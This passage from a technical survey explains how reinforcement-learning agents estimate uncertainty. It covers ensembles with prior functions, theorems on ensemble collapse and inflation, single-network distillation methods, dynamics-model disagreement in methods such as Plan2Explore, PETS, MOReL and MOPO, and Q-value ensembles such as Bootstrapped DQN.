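Prior functions matter most when rewards are rare. If every reward so far has been zero, every resample of the data also contains only zero rewards, and the members of an ensemble without priors may all predict a value of zero everywhere. On a task where the agent had to swing up a pole and balance it, only the ensemble with prior functions earned any positive reward. However, the priors also enter the temporal-difference targets and can disturb learning.

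### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot reduce

Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that ensemble disagreement tracks the training procedure instead of epistemic uncertainty. The argument begins with a construction that closely matches the fork with two buttons. It has two regions, and all the data come from the first, where outcomes are fair coin tosses. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines the outcome in the second region and has no effect in the first.

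A robot that presses only the left button is in this situation. It learns nothing about the right button however often it presses the left one, so the mutual information between the hidden bit and the right button's outcome stays at 1 bit. A single press of the right button would reduce the mutual information to 0.

Two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty give different results in this case. One equates it with the mutual information, and the other with the uncertainty that disappears as more training data arrive. The uncertainty about the right button is epistemic by the first definition but not by the second. It isn't aleatoric either, because someone who knew the hidden bit could predict the outcome perfectly. Young concludes that reducibility depends on how an agent can collect data, and distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from uncertainty that only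 data from elsewhere would reduce.

One could object that "reducible" only ever meant reducible by some data. Young answers that this already makes reducibility relative to how the data is collected, and that researchers rely on the stricter meaning when they validate an estimator by showing that its estimates shrink as the dataset grows. Charpentier and colleagues state the requirement more carefully, asking that an agent become more confident about states from its training environment. The construction does not contradict this requirement.

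More data can even increase epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two fair coins lie hidden, and a lamp is on if they show different faces. At first, knowing one coin would not help to predict the other. Once the agent has seen the lamp, it would settle the matter, so the mutual information between the coins rises from 0 to 1 bit. In one of Young's simulations, the mutual information at a point outside the data rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the dataset grew from 2 to 32 observations. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

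Alamri and colleagues point out that the classification also depends on which model the agent uses. If the agent acts on one ensemble member, as in Thompson sampling, disagreement is uncertainty about the choice of member. If it acts on the members' combined prediction, it makes no such choice, and the disagreement becomes part of that prediction's entropy.

### Collapse and inflation

Young's case against ensembles consists of two theorems. The collapse theorem has three premises:

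- The prediction that an ideal Bayesian would make is within the networks' reach, and it is the only one that minimizes the expected log loss.
- With enough training, every member converges to this prediction, whatever its random starting point.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and equals zero when all members agree.

Disagreement therefore falls to zero however many members there are, while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. For the right button, the best single prediction is a payout half of the time, so fully trained members all predict this and agree. Members drawn from the posterior would instead predict "always" or "never" in equal numbers and disagree by 1 bit.

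Young tested this on a noisy version in which the outcome in the second region is 1 with probability either 10% or 90%. The true mutual information is 0.3681 nats, but disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end.

The inflation theorem, the linear result derived above, is named for the opposite error, in which ensemble variance overstates uncertainty. If the true weights are known, there is no epistemic uncertainty, but the ensemble variance is still $\alpha^2 \lVert P x_* \rVert^2$ and grows without limit as $\alpha$ increases. With 60 weights, 20 observations and 256 members, the measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9% across initial scales that differed by a factor of about 300. The measured variance equalled the posterior variance only where $\alpha$ equalled $\tau$.

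How much of this applies to reinforcement learning depends on the agent. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset is in the position Young describes. An exploring agent can press the right button, and in the noisy version a single press lowers the mutual information from 0.368 to 0.146 nats. But it has no incentive to go there, because both directions at the fork have the same average value and a collapsed ensemble adds no bonus to either. Occasional random actions reduce the uncertainty only slowly. By Young's bound, if one observation in a thousand comes from the second region, at least a quarter of the uncertainty remains after 780 observations.

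The premise of a unique best prediction fits an agent trained across many environments, where the loss includes right buttons of both kinds, but not an ordinary ensemble trained in one environment. If nobody has pressed the right button in that environment, no term of the loss involves it, and many different predictions about it fit the data equally well. The collapse theorem then does not apply, although the ensemble members may still agree because they generalize in the same way.

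The inflation theorem describes such an ensemble better, but it assumes a linear model, noise-free data and training to convergence. A reinforcement-learning agent trains on noisy targets that change as it learns, so the exact formula does not hold, but the dependence on the initial scale is likely to remain.

The main reply to Young is that an ensemble does sample a posterior if its initial weights come from the prior and its training is anchored. Young accepts this and presents the inflation theorem as a description of ensembles that meet neither condition, as most in practice do not. The theorems therefore show that ordinary training does not guarantee posterior samples, but they do not apply to correctly built ensembles. Designers of those ensembles must still choose $\tau$. Every Bayesian method requires such a choice, and a bad one goes uncorrected where there are no data.

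Even a correct posterior covers only the models that the chosen family can express. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how much this matters. It splits the avoidable part of an average member's loss into the part that combining the members removes, which measures their disagreement, and the part that remains because they share the error. The fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in model size lowers the disagreement by 24% to 37% and the shared error by 42% to 53%. Disagreement therefore captures a growing share of the avoidable loss in larger models, but never all of it.

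Charpentier and colleagues noted in 2022 that there was no explicit evidence that ensemble disagreement shrinks with more data. In the small character-level models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained, disagreement changed little with more data after an early phase. It was lower when ensemble members shared more of their training before separating, which counts against saving compute by branching members off late from one network.

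### Very wide networks

The linear derivation extends to neural networks if they are wide enough. As the layers become wider, each weight has to move less to fit the data, and the network's output becomes an almost linear function of the changes in its weights. The neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x,x')$ then describes training completely. It is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at $x$ and $x'$, and measures how strongly a training step on $x'$ changes the prediction for $x$. For infinitely wide networks, the kernel is the same for every random initialization and stays constant during training.

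If $X$ are the training inputs, $Y$ their labels and $f_0$ the network's function before training, the trained network is

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y - f_0(X)\big).$$

Training corrects the errors of $f_0$ at the data and extends these corrections to similar inputs. The members differ only through $f_0$, a random function with its own covariance $\kappa(x,x')$.

The result is a Bayesian posterior only if $\kappa$ and $\Theta$ are proportional. In the linear model, both are multiples of $x \cdot x'$, so the ensemble's variance is off by the same factor everywhere. In a deep network, $\kappa$ equals only the last layer's contribution to $\Theta$. The earlier layers also contribute to $\Theta$ because they are trained, but they add no matching variance at initialization. He et al. prove that, with noise-free data, a standard ensemble of very wide networks never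 has more variance than the posterior whose prior covariance is $\Theta$.

The ensemble understates the posterior variance by a factor that depends on the input. Suppose there is one training input, and $\kappa$ and the earlier layers' contribution both equal 1 between any input and itself. If both are 0 between the training input and a distant query, the ensemble variance at that query is 1 and the posterior variance is 2, a factor of 2. If they are 0.9 and 0.5, respectively, between the training input and a nearby query, the variances are 0.23 and 1.02, a factor of 4.4. No single bonus weight can correct the ensemble variance at both queries.

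He et al. supply the missing variance by adding a fixed random function to each ensemble member, built from the gradients of the earlier layers at initialization. This takes little extra computation, and in the limit of infinite width each trained member becomes an exact draw from the posterior. In a test with 20 training points and networks of width 512, the modified ensemble was the only one of three whose variance matched that of the exact posterior.

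On real data, the benefit depended on how unfamiliar the inputs were. In predicting flight delays, the modified ensemble was slightly worse than a standard one on flights soon after the training period and better on much later ones. After training on handwritten digits, its error rate on digits was about 0.2 percentage points higher than the standard ensemble's. On a mixture of digits and letters, where every answer for a letter counts as wrong, its error rate was over 15% lower among predictions made with at least 60% confidence. The same comparison on colour photographs showed no clear difference.

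An important gap in the theory is that networks in this limit do not learn new features during training, unlike the networks that agents use.

### One network in place of an ensemble

Since the variance of a wide ensemble follows a formula, a single network can learn to predict it. An older method, random network distillation, does something similar. It trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on the agent's data, and uses the remaining error as a measure of novelty. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the ensemble variance. Averaging the squared error over $K$ outputs of one network estimates this variance as precisely as $K+1$ ensemble members do. The proof needs these outputs to be independent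 even though they share layers, which holds only without feature learning. With a correction like that of He and colleagues, the errors become exact draws from the posterior, shifted to have mean zero.

Contextual Similarity Distillation, introduced by Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025) in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, aims at the variance of the corrected ensemble directly:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x).$$

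Inverting the matrix $\Theta(X,X)$ is impractical for large datasets, but ordinary training can replace the inversion, because the second term is what a wide network would predict at $x$ if its training labels were the similarities $\Theta(X,x)$. In the two-dimensional example with $\tau = 1$, the similarity is the dot product, so the query $(1,1)$ has a similarity of 2 with itself and 1 with the training input $(1,0)$. A model that learns the label 1 at $(1,0)$ has weights $(1,0)$ and predicts 1 at the query. The variance is therefore $2 - 1 = 1$, as in the table.

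This would require a new network for every query. The method instead trains one network on many pairs, with both the data point and the query as inputs. It also approximates $\Theta$ by the last layer's contribution. Both steps depart from the exact theory, and so does the fact that an agent's dataset grows during training.

The researchers trained classifiers on one of four image datasets and measured how often the method assigned an unfamiliar image more uncertainty than a familiar one. It did so 96.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% for random network distillation, 94.0% for an ensemble of 15 and 92.3% for an ensemble of 3. Using unlabelled images from the unfamiliar datasets during training raised the figure to 98.6%. These scores measure only the order of the estimates, so they do not show whether the variances were the right size.

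The method was tested as an exploration bonus in three versions of a 3D maze whose only reward was at the goal. It was the only method compared that found the goal in all ten runs of every version.

These two methods measure how unfamiliar the current input is, so they miss uncertainty that lies further ahead. Universal Value-Function Uncertainties, from Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, applies the copying idea to Q-values. A fixed random network $g$ defines an artificial reward

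$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a'),$$

for which $g$ itself is the correct Q-function. A second network $u$ learns Q-values for this reward by temporal-difference training on the agent's data. If the data cover everything the policy will encounter, $u$ recovers $g$. Otherwise the squared difference between them measures the uncertainty.

At the fork, suppose $g$ is 0.5 for going right and −1 for pressing the right button. The artificial reward for going right is $0.5 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.4$. The robot has never pressed the right button, so $u$ keeps its initial value there, say 0.2. Training then sets $u$ for going right to $1.4 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 1.58$. This differs from $g$ by 1.08, which is $\gamma$ times the difference of 1.2 at the button. The robot has walked the right-hand corridor many times, but the method still assigns uncertainty to entering it. Going left has an error of 0, because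 the data include the press that ends the episode.

In the limit of infinite width, half the expected squared difference equals the variance of an ordinary ensemble of Q-functions, provided that temporal-difference training converges. This ensemble lacks the correction by He and colleagues, so the method has the same errors of scale. The method also ignores noise in the real rewards, because it doesn't use those rewards in its calculation. One press of the left button brings the error there to 0, although a single toss reveals little about a coin's bias. An ensemble without perturbed labels has the same fault, because all its members fit the same observed reward.

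The test used a fixed dataset from a grid world in which the agent must open a door of a given colour. The policy that collected the data was expert at most tasks but failed systematically at some, such as reaching doors on the north wall. Before each episode, the agent could reject a set number of tasks and then had to perform one of the others. The table gives the average return on the smallest and largest grids. The ensembles used randomized prior functions.

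| Basis for rejecting tasks | Smallest grid | Largest grid |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| Universal Value-Function Uncertainties | 10.54 | 6.72 |

The single model performed about as well as an ensemble of 35. Random network distillation did worse than random choice. The data contained most of the starting situations, including those of tasks that the collecting policy failed, so the novelty of a starting situation was a poor guide to which tasks to reject. This test, like the image test, depends only on how the method ranks its estimates.

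## Disagreement between learned models of the environment

An agent can estimate its uncertainty before it has seen any reward by comparing the predictions of several dynamics models. A dynamics model is a network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. If the models learn from the same transitions, their predictions should differ most where the agent has little data.

### From several predicted states to one number

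Each recorded transition provides the state and action as input and the next state as the label. Many of these networks instead predict the change from the current state, which focuses training on the action's effect. The members differ in the same ways as those of a deep ensemble, and often each also trains on its own bootstrap sample (a random sample drawn with replacement).

A predicted state is a vector, so the members' predictions have a covariance matrix $C$. Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022), in *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, reduce it to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. For $M$ members with predictions $\hat s_m$ and average $\bar s$,

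$$\mathrm{tr}(C) = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}_m(\hat s_{m,j}) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_m \lVert \hat s_m - \bar s \rVert^2,$$

where $j$ runs over the state variables. Some methods divide by $M$ instead.

Suppose a robot's state consists of its position along a corridor and its heading, and three members predict the result of two actions.

| Action | Predicted positions (m) | Predicted headings (rad) | Position variance | Heading variance | Trace |
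|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Turn | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Turning appears twice as uncertain as driving. If the engineer records positions in centimetres, the traces become 400.01 for driving and 100.09 for turning, so driving appears about four times as uncertain as turning. Changing the units doesn't change how much the robot has learned, but an exploration bonus based on the trace would now favour driving over turning.

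A common remedy is to divide each variable by its standard deviation in the data. This removes the units, but it gives a large weight to any variable that has barely changed so far, even if it is unimportant. The trace also ignores the off-diagonal entries of $C$. For driving, the members that predict a larger position also predict a larger heading, which gives a covariance of 0.02. Assigning the same headings to the members in reverse order would change the covariance to −0.02 but leave the trace at 0.05.

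### Why disagreement ignores noise

An older exploration bonus rewards the agent for its prediction error, the gap between the predicted and the observed next state. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) proposed replacing this error with the variance of the ensemble members' predictions, because prediction error never disappears where outcomes are random.

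Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random whenever the agent presses a remote control. For a prediction $c$ of the outcome $y$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-c)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(y) + \big(c - \mathbb{E}[y]\big)^2.$$

Only the second term depends on $c$, so training moves every member's prediction towards the mean, 0.5. The prediction error remains at 0.25 however often the agent presses, so an agent rewarded for prediction error would never stop pressing. But the members' predictions converge. If each member predicts the average of its own bootstrap sample of $n$ presses, the variance across members is about $0.25/n$, which is 0.025 after ten presses and 0.00025 after a thousand.

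This argument holds only if the agent has enough data at the input or at similar ones, because until then noise raises the disagreement too. The members must also predict means, and the bonus must compare only those means. If each member instead drew a random outcome from a predicted distribution, the variance across members would stay at 0.25. The networks also have to learn the average outcome without memorizing individual ones. With very little data, the disagreement can also be too low. After a single press, every bootstrap sample contains the same outcome, so members that fit it exactly agree completely about a screen they have seen only once.

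Pathak and colleagues tested the argument on images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another image of a 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed higher for the 1s even after training converged, but disagreement among the five ensemble members fell almost to zero for both. In a 3D maze, an agent with the disagreement bonus did about as well as one with a prediction-error bonus, and did better than it when the maze contained a television that showed random images at the press of a button.

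When the networks all predict the same average, the agent can also miss things it could learn. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm pushing a bunch of keys. The motion of each key is extremely hard to predict, though not random. Networks too small to learn it may all settle on the same average, and the agent then stops exploring the keys. This saves time if no available model could predict the motion better, but disagreement alone doesn't show whether one could.

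The disagreement bonus doesn't depend on the observed next state, so the agent can compute how the bonus changes with its action and improve the policy directly by gradient descent. A real robot arm trained this way touched unfamiliar objects in 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm trained on prediction error by ordinary reinforcement learning. The two trained arms differed in both the bonus and the training method, so the result does not show how much the bonus contributed.

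### Planning with an ensemble

Because computing disagreement does not require the next state, an agent can also compute it for imagined states. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin et al., 2020) uses this to explore from camera images. Its agent, Plan2Explore, has a world model that converts each image into a short vector, called an embedding, and predicts future sequences in a compact internal state. Five small networks take the internal state and an action and predict the next embedding. The exploration bonus is the variance of their predictions. The agent trains its exploration policy entirely on imagined sequences, follows it in the environment and adds the new data to the training set. When it later receives a reward function, it learns the task inside the same world model.

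Sekar and colleagues derive the bonus from the mutual information between the next embedding and the right model. This mutual information is the total entropy minus the expected entropy. Each member predicts a normal distribution with the same fixed variance, so the expected entropy is constant. The total entropy has no closed form, but it grows as the members' means move apart, so the bonus uses the variance of the means instead.

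Plan2Explore uses the variance of its ensemble members' predicted means as a substitute for information gain. This substitute is inaccurate when some places are noisier than others, because every member assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. If the members' means differ equally in a quiet place and a noisy one, both places get the same bonus, although an observation in the noisy place is less informative. The five networks also share one encoder, so they cannot disagree about image details that the encoder discards.

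Across 20 simulated control tasks, policies trained after the method's reward-free exploration outperformed those from earlier exploration methods and nearly matched an agent that had received rewards throughout. *Learning to See through Action* (2026), which uses a world model's curiosity signal to help a robot collect images, still describes latent disagreement as one of the main ways to explore with a world model.

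Sancaktar and colleagues show how much the estimate depends on the type of network. Their agent searches for the sequence of actions with the largest total disagreement, measured by the trace. They compared ensembles of ordinary networks with ensembles of graph neural networks, which represent each object separately and model the interactions between pairs. In a simulated playground, the disagreement of the graph networks was concentrated around the objects after 25 rounds of training. The ordinary networks took more than 100 rounds to give useful estimates, and their disagreement was also high near the walls. Although the formula was the same, the agent reached the objects much earlier with the graph networks.

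An ensemble can also help an agent without any bonus for disagreement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a planner with five networks trained on bootstrap samples. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. To evaluate a sequence of actions, PETS sends 20 simulated copies of the current state, called particles, through the networks and averages their rewards. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. Disagreement affects the choice of actions only by changing the expected reward, and Chua and colleagues left exploration to future work.

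PETS can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty if each particle stays with one ensemble member. The average variance among particles of the same member measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance between the members' averages measures epistemic uncertainty. With only four particles per member, however, those averages are noisy, which adds about a quarter of the aleatoric variance to the epistemic estimate.

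The predicted variances were at least as important to PETS as the ensemble. In the PETS paper's comparison of models, ensembles with predicted variances generally earned the most reward, and a single network with a predicted variance ranked above an ensemble of networks that predicted only means.

### Penalties for a fixed dataset

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset uses the ensemble to avoid states its models predict badly. Two methods from 2020, MOReL and MOPO, do this with different quantities.

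Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, train four networks and compute the largest distance between any two of their mean predictions,

$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \lVert \mu_i(s,a) - \mu_j(s,a) \rVert.$$

If the largest distance between any two members' predictions exceeds a threshold, the method treats the state and action as unknown. In the model that the agent learns from, an unknown action leads to a final state with a large negative reward. The formula computes the distance in the original units of the state variables, so a suitable threshold depends on their scale as well as on the number of members. For normally distributed predictions of one variable, the largest distance averages 2.1 standard deviations with four members and 3.1 with ten. Kidambi and colleagues prove that the agent's return in this model is approximately a lower bound on its real return, provided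 that the model is accurate for every state and action treated as known, which agreement among four networks does not guarantee.

MOPO, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, introduced, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward $\hat r$:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda \max_i \lVert \Sigma_i(s,a) \rVert_F.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a weight, and $\Sigma_i$ stands for the standard deviations that member $i$ predicts for the next state and reward. The norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The penalty therefore depends on the largest spread that any one member predicts, not on the distance between the members' means.

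The following table compares the measures for three ensemble members that predict one variable. In the first case, the members have learned that the outcome is random. In the second, they have no relevant training data, and each assigns high probability to a different outcome.

| | Noisy but familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 0, 0, 0 | −2, 0, 2 |
| Standard deviation each member predicts | 2 | 0.1 |
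| Variance of means (as in Plan2Explore) | 0 | 4 |
| Largest distance between means (MOReL) | 0 | 4 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 2 | 0.1 |

MOPO's penalty is high for the noisy case and low for the unfamiliar one, the reverse of what a measure of epistemic uncertainty should give. Chua and colleagues warn that the predicted variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data, which is why the penalty can be low for the unfamiliar case.

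*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) accordingly labels this penalty "Max Aleatoric", and *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) correctly describes it as a maximum standard deviation. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in "MOPO-style methods" as typically epistemic and estimated by ensemble disagreement. This is true of some successors, such as the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which penalizes epistemic uncertainty in a robot's imagined transitions, but not of MOPO itself.

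Yu and colleagues compared their penalty with a true measure of disagreement, the largest distance of any member's mean from the ensemble average. The table below gives average returns on four tasks. In the first two, simulated robots learned from recorded data how to run. In the other two, they had to jump or run at an angle, which the recorded robots had not been trained to do.

| Penalty | Cheetah, running | Walker, running | Cheetah, jumping | Ant, running at an angle |
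|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement of means | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 | – | 3,819 | – |

A penalty was essential on the new tasks but made no difference for the running cheetah. Predicted spread did as well as disagreement on the familiar tasks and somewhat better on the new ones.

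Predicted variance probably works as a penalty in these simulators because their physics is deterministic, so the variance cannot reflect real noise and has to reflect the network's own errors. In an environment with random outcomes, the same penalty would also keep the agent away from states where outcomes are random but the model predicts their distribution well. The results support using predicted variance as a penalty in these simulators, but they do not establish it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

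MOReL's average score on the standard D4RL benchmark was 64, compared with 37 for MOPO. This gap is little evidence of which measure of uncertainty is better, because the two methods used different versions of the data and MOReL's agent received a velocity that the standard observations leave out. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) cites evidence that no single penalty performs best in all environments.

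### One density model in place of an ensemble

An agent may not need an ensemble in a deterministic simulator if predicted variance works there. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) tested this in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* with an autoregressive model, which predicts the state variables one at a time and uses each prediction as an input for the next. It can therefore learn dependencies between variables, such as the sine and cosine of an angle. They trained the agent as in MOPO, with the single model's predicted standard deviation as the penalty. For the comparison ensemble, they chose the best of three penalties, including those of MOPO and MOReL.

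The four datasets come from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Calibration error is the largest gap between predicted and observed frequencies, and is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. Explained variance measures the accuracy of predictions ten steps ahead, and its best value is 1. A fully trained agent scores 100. Each pair lists the autoregressive model first and the ensemble second.

| Dataset | One-step calibration error | Explained variance at ten steps | Agent's score |
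|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.50 / 0.94 | 31 / 32 |
| Half-trained agent | 0.06 / 0.23 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 67 / 14 |
| Training history of that agent | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.96 / 0.70 | 71 / 29 |
| Half-trained and expert agents | 0.06 / 0.23 | 0.88 / 0.97 | 64 / 32 |

The autoregressive model was better calibrated than the ensemble on all four datasets, and its agent scored roughly two to five times as high on three of them. The ensemble overestimated its errors. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each member's predicted variance was already about right, so adding the variance of the means made the total too large. In a deterministic environment, this amounts to counting the same error twice.

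The autoregressive model was less reliable over ten steps. It was worse than the ensemble on two datasets and worse than an ordinary single network on all three datasets where the researchers tested one. They suggest that rare large errors count little in one-step training but accumulate over several steps.

These results come from one robot and three runs per setting, and the researchers selected the best agents by testing them in the real simulator. The experiment shows that a single well-calibrated model can be enough for a deterministic system, but not that it could distinguish missing data from noise in a stochastic system.

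### Errors that do not matter and errors that grow

An agent with a known task needs to know how model errors affect its return, which one-step disagreement does not measure. Yu and colleagues give the exact relation. Let $\eta$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $\hat\eta$ its expected return in the learned model. Then

$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \text{model}}\big[V^\pi(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \text{real}}\big[V^\pi(s')\big]\Big],$$

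where $V^\pi(s')$ is the expected return from state $s'$ in the real environment. The outer expectation is a discounted sum over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. A wrong prediction therefore matters only if the predicted state and the real one differ in value. Since $V^\pi$ is unknown, Yu and colleagues replace the difference in value with an upper bound based on the size of the model error, and so also penalize errors that are harmless.

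In the corridor example, suppose the value of a state rises by 10 per metre and falls by 20 per radian. The three states predicted for driving then have values of $18-8$, $20-10$ and $22-12$, so every member gives a value of 10. If the value instead rises by 20 per radian, the same states have values of 26, 30 and 34, with a variance of 16. The trace is 0.05 in both cases. An agent that explores before its task is specified has reason to count every error, because any of them may matter later. Once the task is known, some of the exploration goes to reducing errors that don't affect the value.

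Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, keep the whole covariance matrix, adding the covariance of the ensemble members' means to the average of the members' predicted covariances. For value functions of a suitable form, they use the sum to calculate the next state's expected value exactly. This accounts for how errors in different variables combine and improves the estimate of the expected value, but it does not measure how uncertain that estimate is.

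Small errors can also add up. Suppose each member misjudges the distance the robot moves per step by its own constant amount, with a standard deviation of 0.01 m across members. The one-step variance is 0.0001 m², but after 50 steps the predicted positions have a standard deviation of 0.5 m, a variance of 0.25 m². An agent that adds up the one-step variances gets 0.005 m², which would be correct if the errors were independent from step to step.

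In PETS, particles that keep the same ensemble member reproduce the variance of 0.25, while particles that switch to a random member at every step give a variance of 0.005. Chua and colleagues found that the choice between such schemes only slightly affected the reward. One probable reason is that PETS plans again from the real state after every step, so most of the accumulated error never affects its actions. A policy trained on long model-generated sequences is not corrected in this way. On the D4RL tasks, MOPO limits the accumulated error by generating sequences of only one or five steps.

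## Disagreement between value estimates

Disagreement between dynamics models reflects uncertainty about the next state, but an agent chooses actions by their long-run value. Disagreement within an ensemble of Q-functions, networks that predict this value, can also reflect uncertainty about events many steps ahead. The members' training labels affect how much of that later uncertainty appears in their disagreement at the current state.

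### Each label contains a prediction

In supervised learning, the members train on observed labels, and more data at an input draws their predictions there together. A Q-value has no observed label. Member $i$ trains on a temporal-difference target instead,

$$y_i = r + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a'),$$

which contains the member's own prediction for the next state. Members that disagree about the next state get different labels for the current one, so they keep disagreeing about the current state however often the agent visits it. This is the right behaviour, because visits to the right-hand corridor at the fork reveal nothing about the button at its end.

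Suppose a robot moves through a chain of eleven states with one action in each. The first ten actions each move it one state along and give no reward, and these transitions and rewards are known. The last action ends the episode with an unknown reward, and the ensemble members' estimates $R_i$ of this reward have mean 0 and variance 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each step back multiplies a member's estimate by 0.9, so its Q-value at the start is $0.9^{10} R_i \approx 0.35 R_i$. The variance at the start is therefore $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, or 12% of the variance at the end.

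If all members instead share one target, computed from their average prediction, they all learn the same number one step before the end, and their disagreement disappears. The robot at the start then has no sign that anything ahead is uncertain. The table also includes a third option, common in offline learning, in which the shared target is computed from the lowest of the members' predictions.

| Target, with ten members | Variance at the end | Variance at the start | Average Q-value at the start |
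|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each member | 1 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Shared average | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared minimum | 1 | 0 | −0.54 |

Using the minimum estimate as a shared target passes uncertainty back to earlier states as lower values, not as disagreement. An agent can use these lower values to be cautious, but it cannot tell afterwards whether a low value reflects a poor reward or a lack of data.

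### Ten heads with separate targets

In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) split a Deep Q-Network into ten output branches, called heads, on top of shared layers. Each head predicts Q-values and computes its own targets from a delayed copy of itself. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and follows it until the episode ends, which is an approximate form of Thompson sampling.

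When each head trains on its own targets, a single optimistic head can guide exploration. Suppose the agent has reached the edge of the region it knows, and one head happens to predict a high value for an untried action there. Over repeated training, this head's targets propagate the high value back to the start state, and the agent returns to the edge the next time it picks that head. Averaging over ten heads would reduce the prediction's contribution to a tenth.

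The researchers tested this on chains in which the best policy moves right at every step, so random exploration again takes exponentially long. Only Bootstrapped DQN kept learning on long chains. Two other agents with the same ten heads and the same training failed, one because it picked a new head at every step and the other because it followed the heads' majority vote. Besides estimating uncertainty well, the agent therefore had to follow one head for many steps.

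The "bootstrap" in the name refers to training each head on a different random part of the data. On Atari games, this made little difference, so the researchers trained every head on all the data to save computation. The heads then differed only in their initial weights. Osband and colleagues suggest that separate targets preserve this diversity, because small initial differences can grow as each head fits its own errors. If so, the size of the disagreement need not reflect the posterior, a problem that randomized prior functions later addressed.

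Across 49 Atari games, Bootstrapped DQN reached human performance about 30% faster than the standard agent, although their peak scores were roughly similar. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, Bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames but did not properly learn from this success. The standard agent received no reward in 200 million frames.

Chen, Sidor and colleagues (2017), in *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles*, used the same ten-headed network but replaced the random choice of a head with an upper confidence bound. In each state, the agent takes the action with the largest

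$$\tilde\mu(s,a) + \lambda\,\tilde\sigma(s,a),$$

where $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the heads' Q-values. The weight $\lambda$ was only 0.1, so an action with a standard deviation of 1 wins against a fully known one only if its mean is less than 0.1 lower.

This rule achieved the highest score of four algorithms in 30 of 49 Atari games, with two runs per game. It is unclear how much of the gain came from exploration. Even without a bonus, a majority vote among the heads outperformed Bootstrapped DQN and a standard agent. In the five games with sparse rewards, where exploration should matter most, the vote and the upper confidence bound each came first in two. These results are consistent with most of the gain coming from better decisions made by combining ten heads, and less from the bonus.

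### Adding variances along a path

Methods without an ensemble can also carry uncertainty back from distant states. Many exploration methods compute a bonus at each step, proportional to the standard deviation of the agent's local estimate, and let ordinary Q-learning add up the bonuses. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2017) shows that this total overstates the uncertainty.

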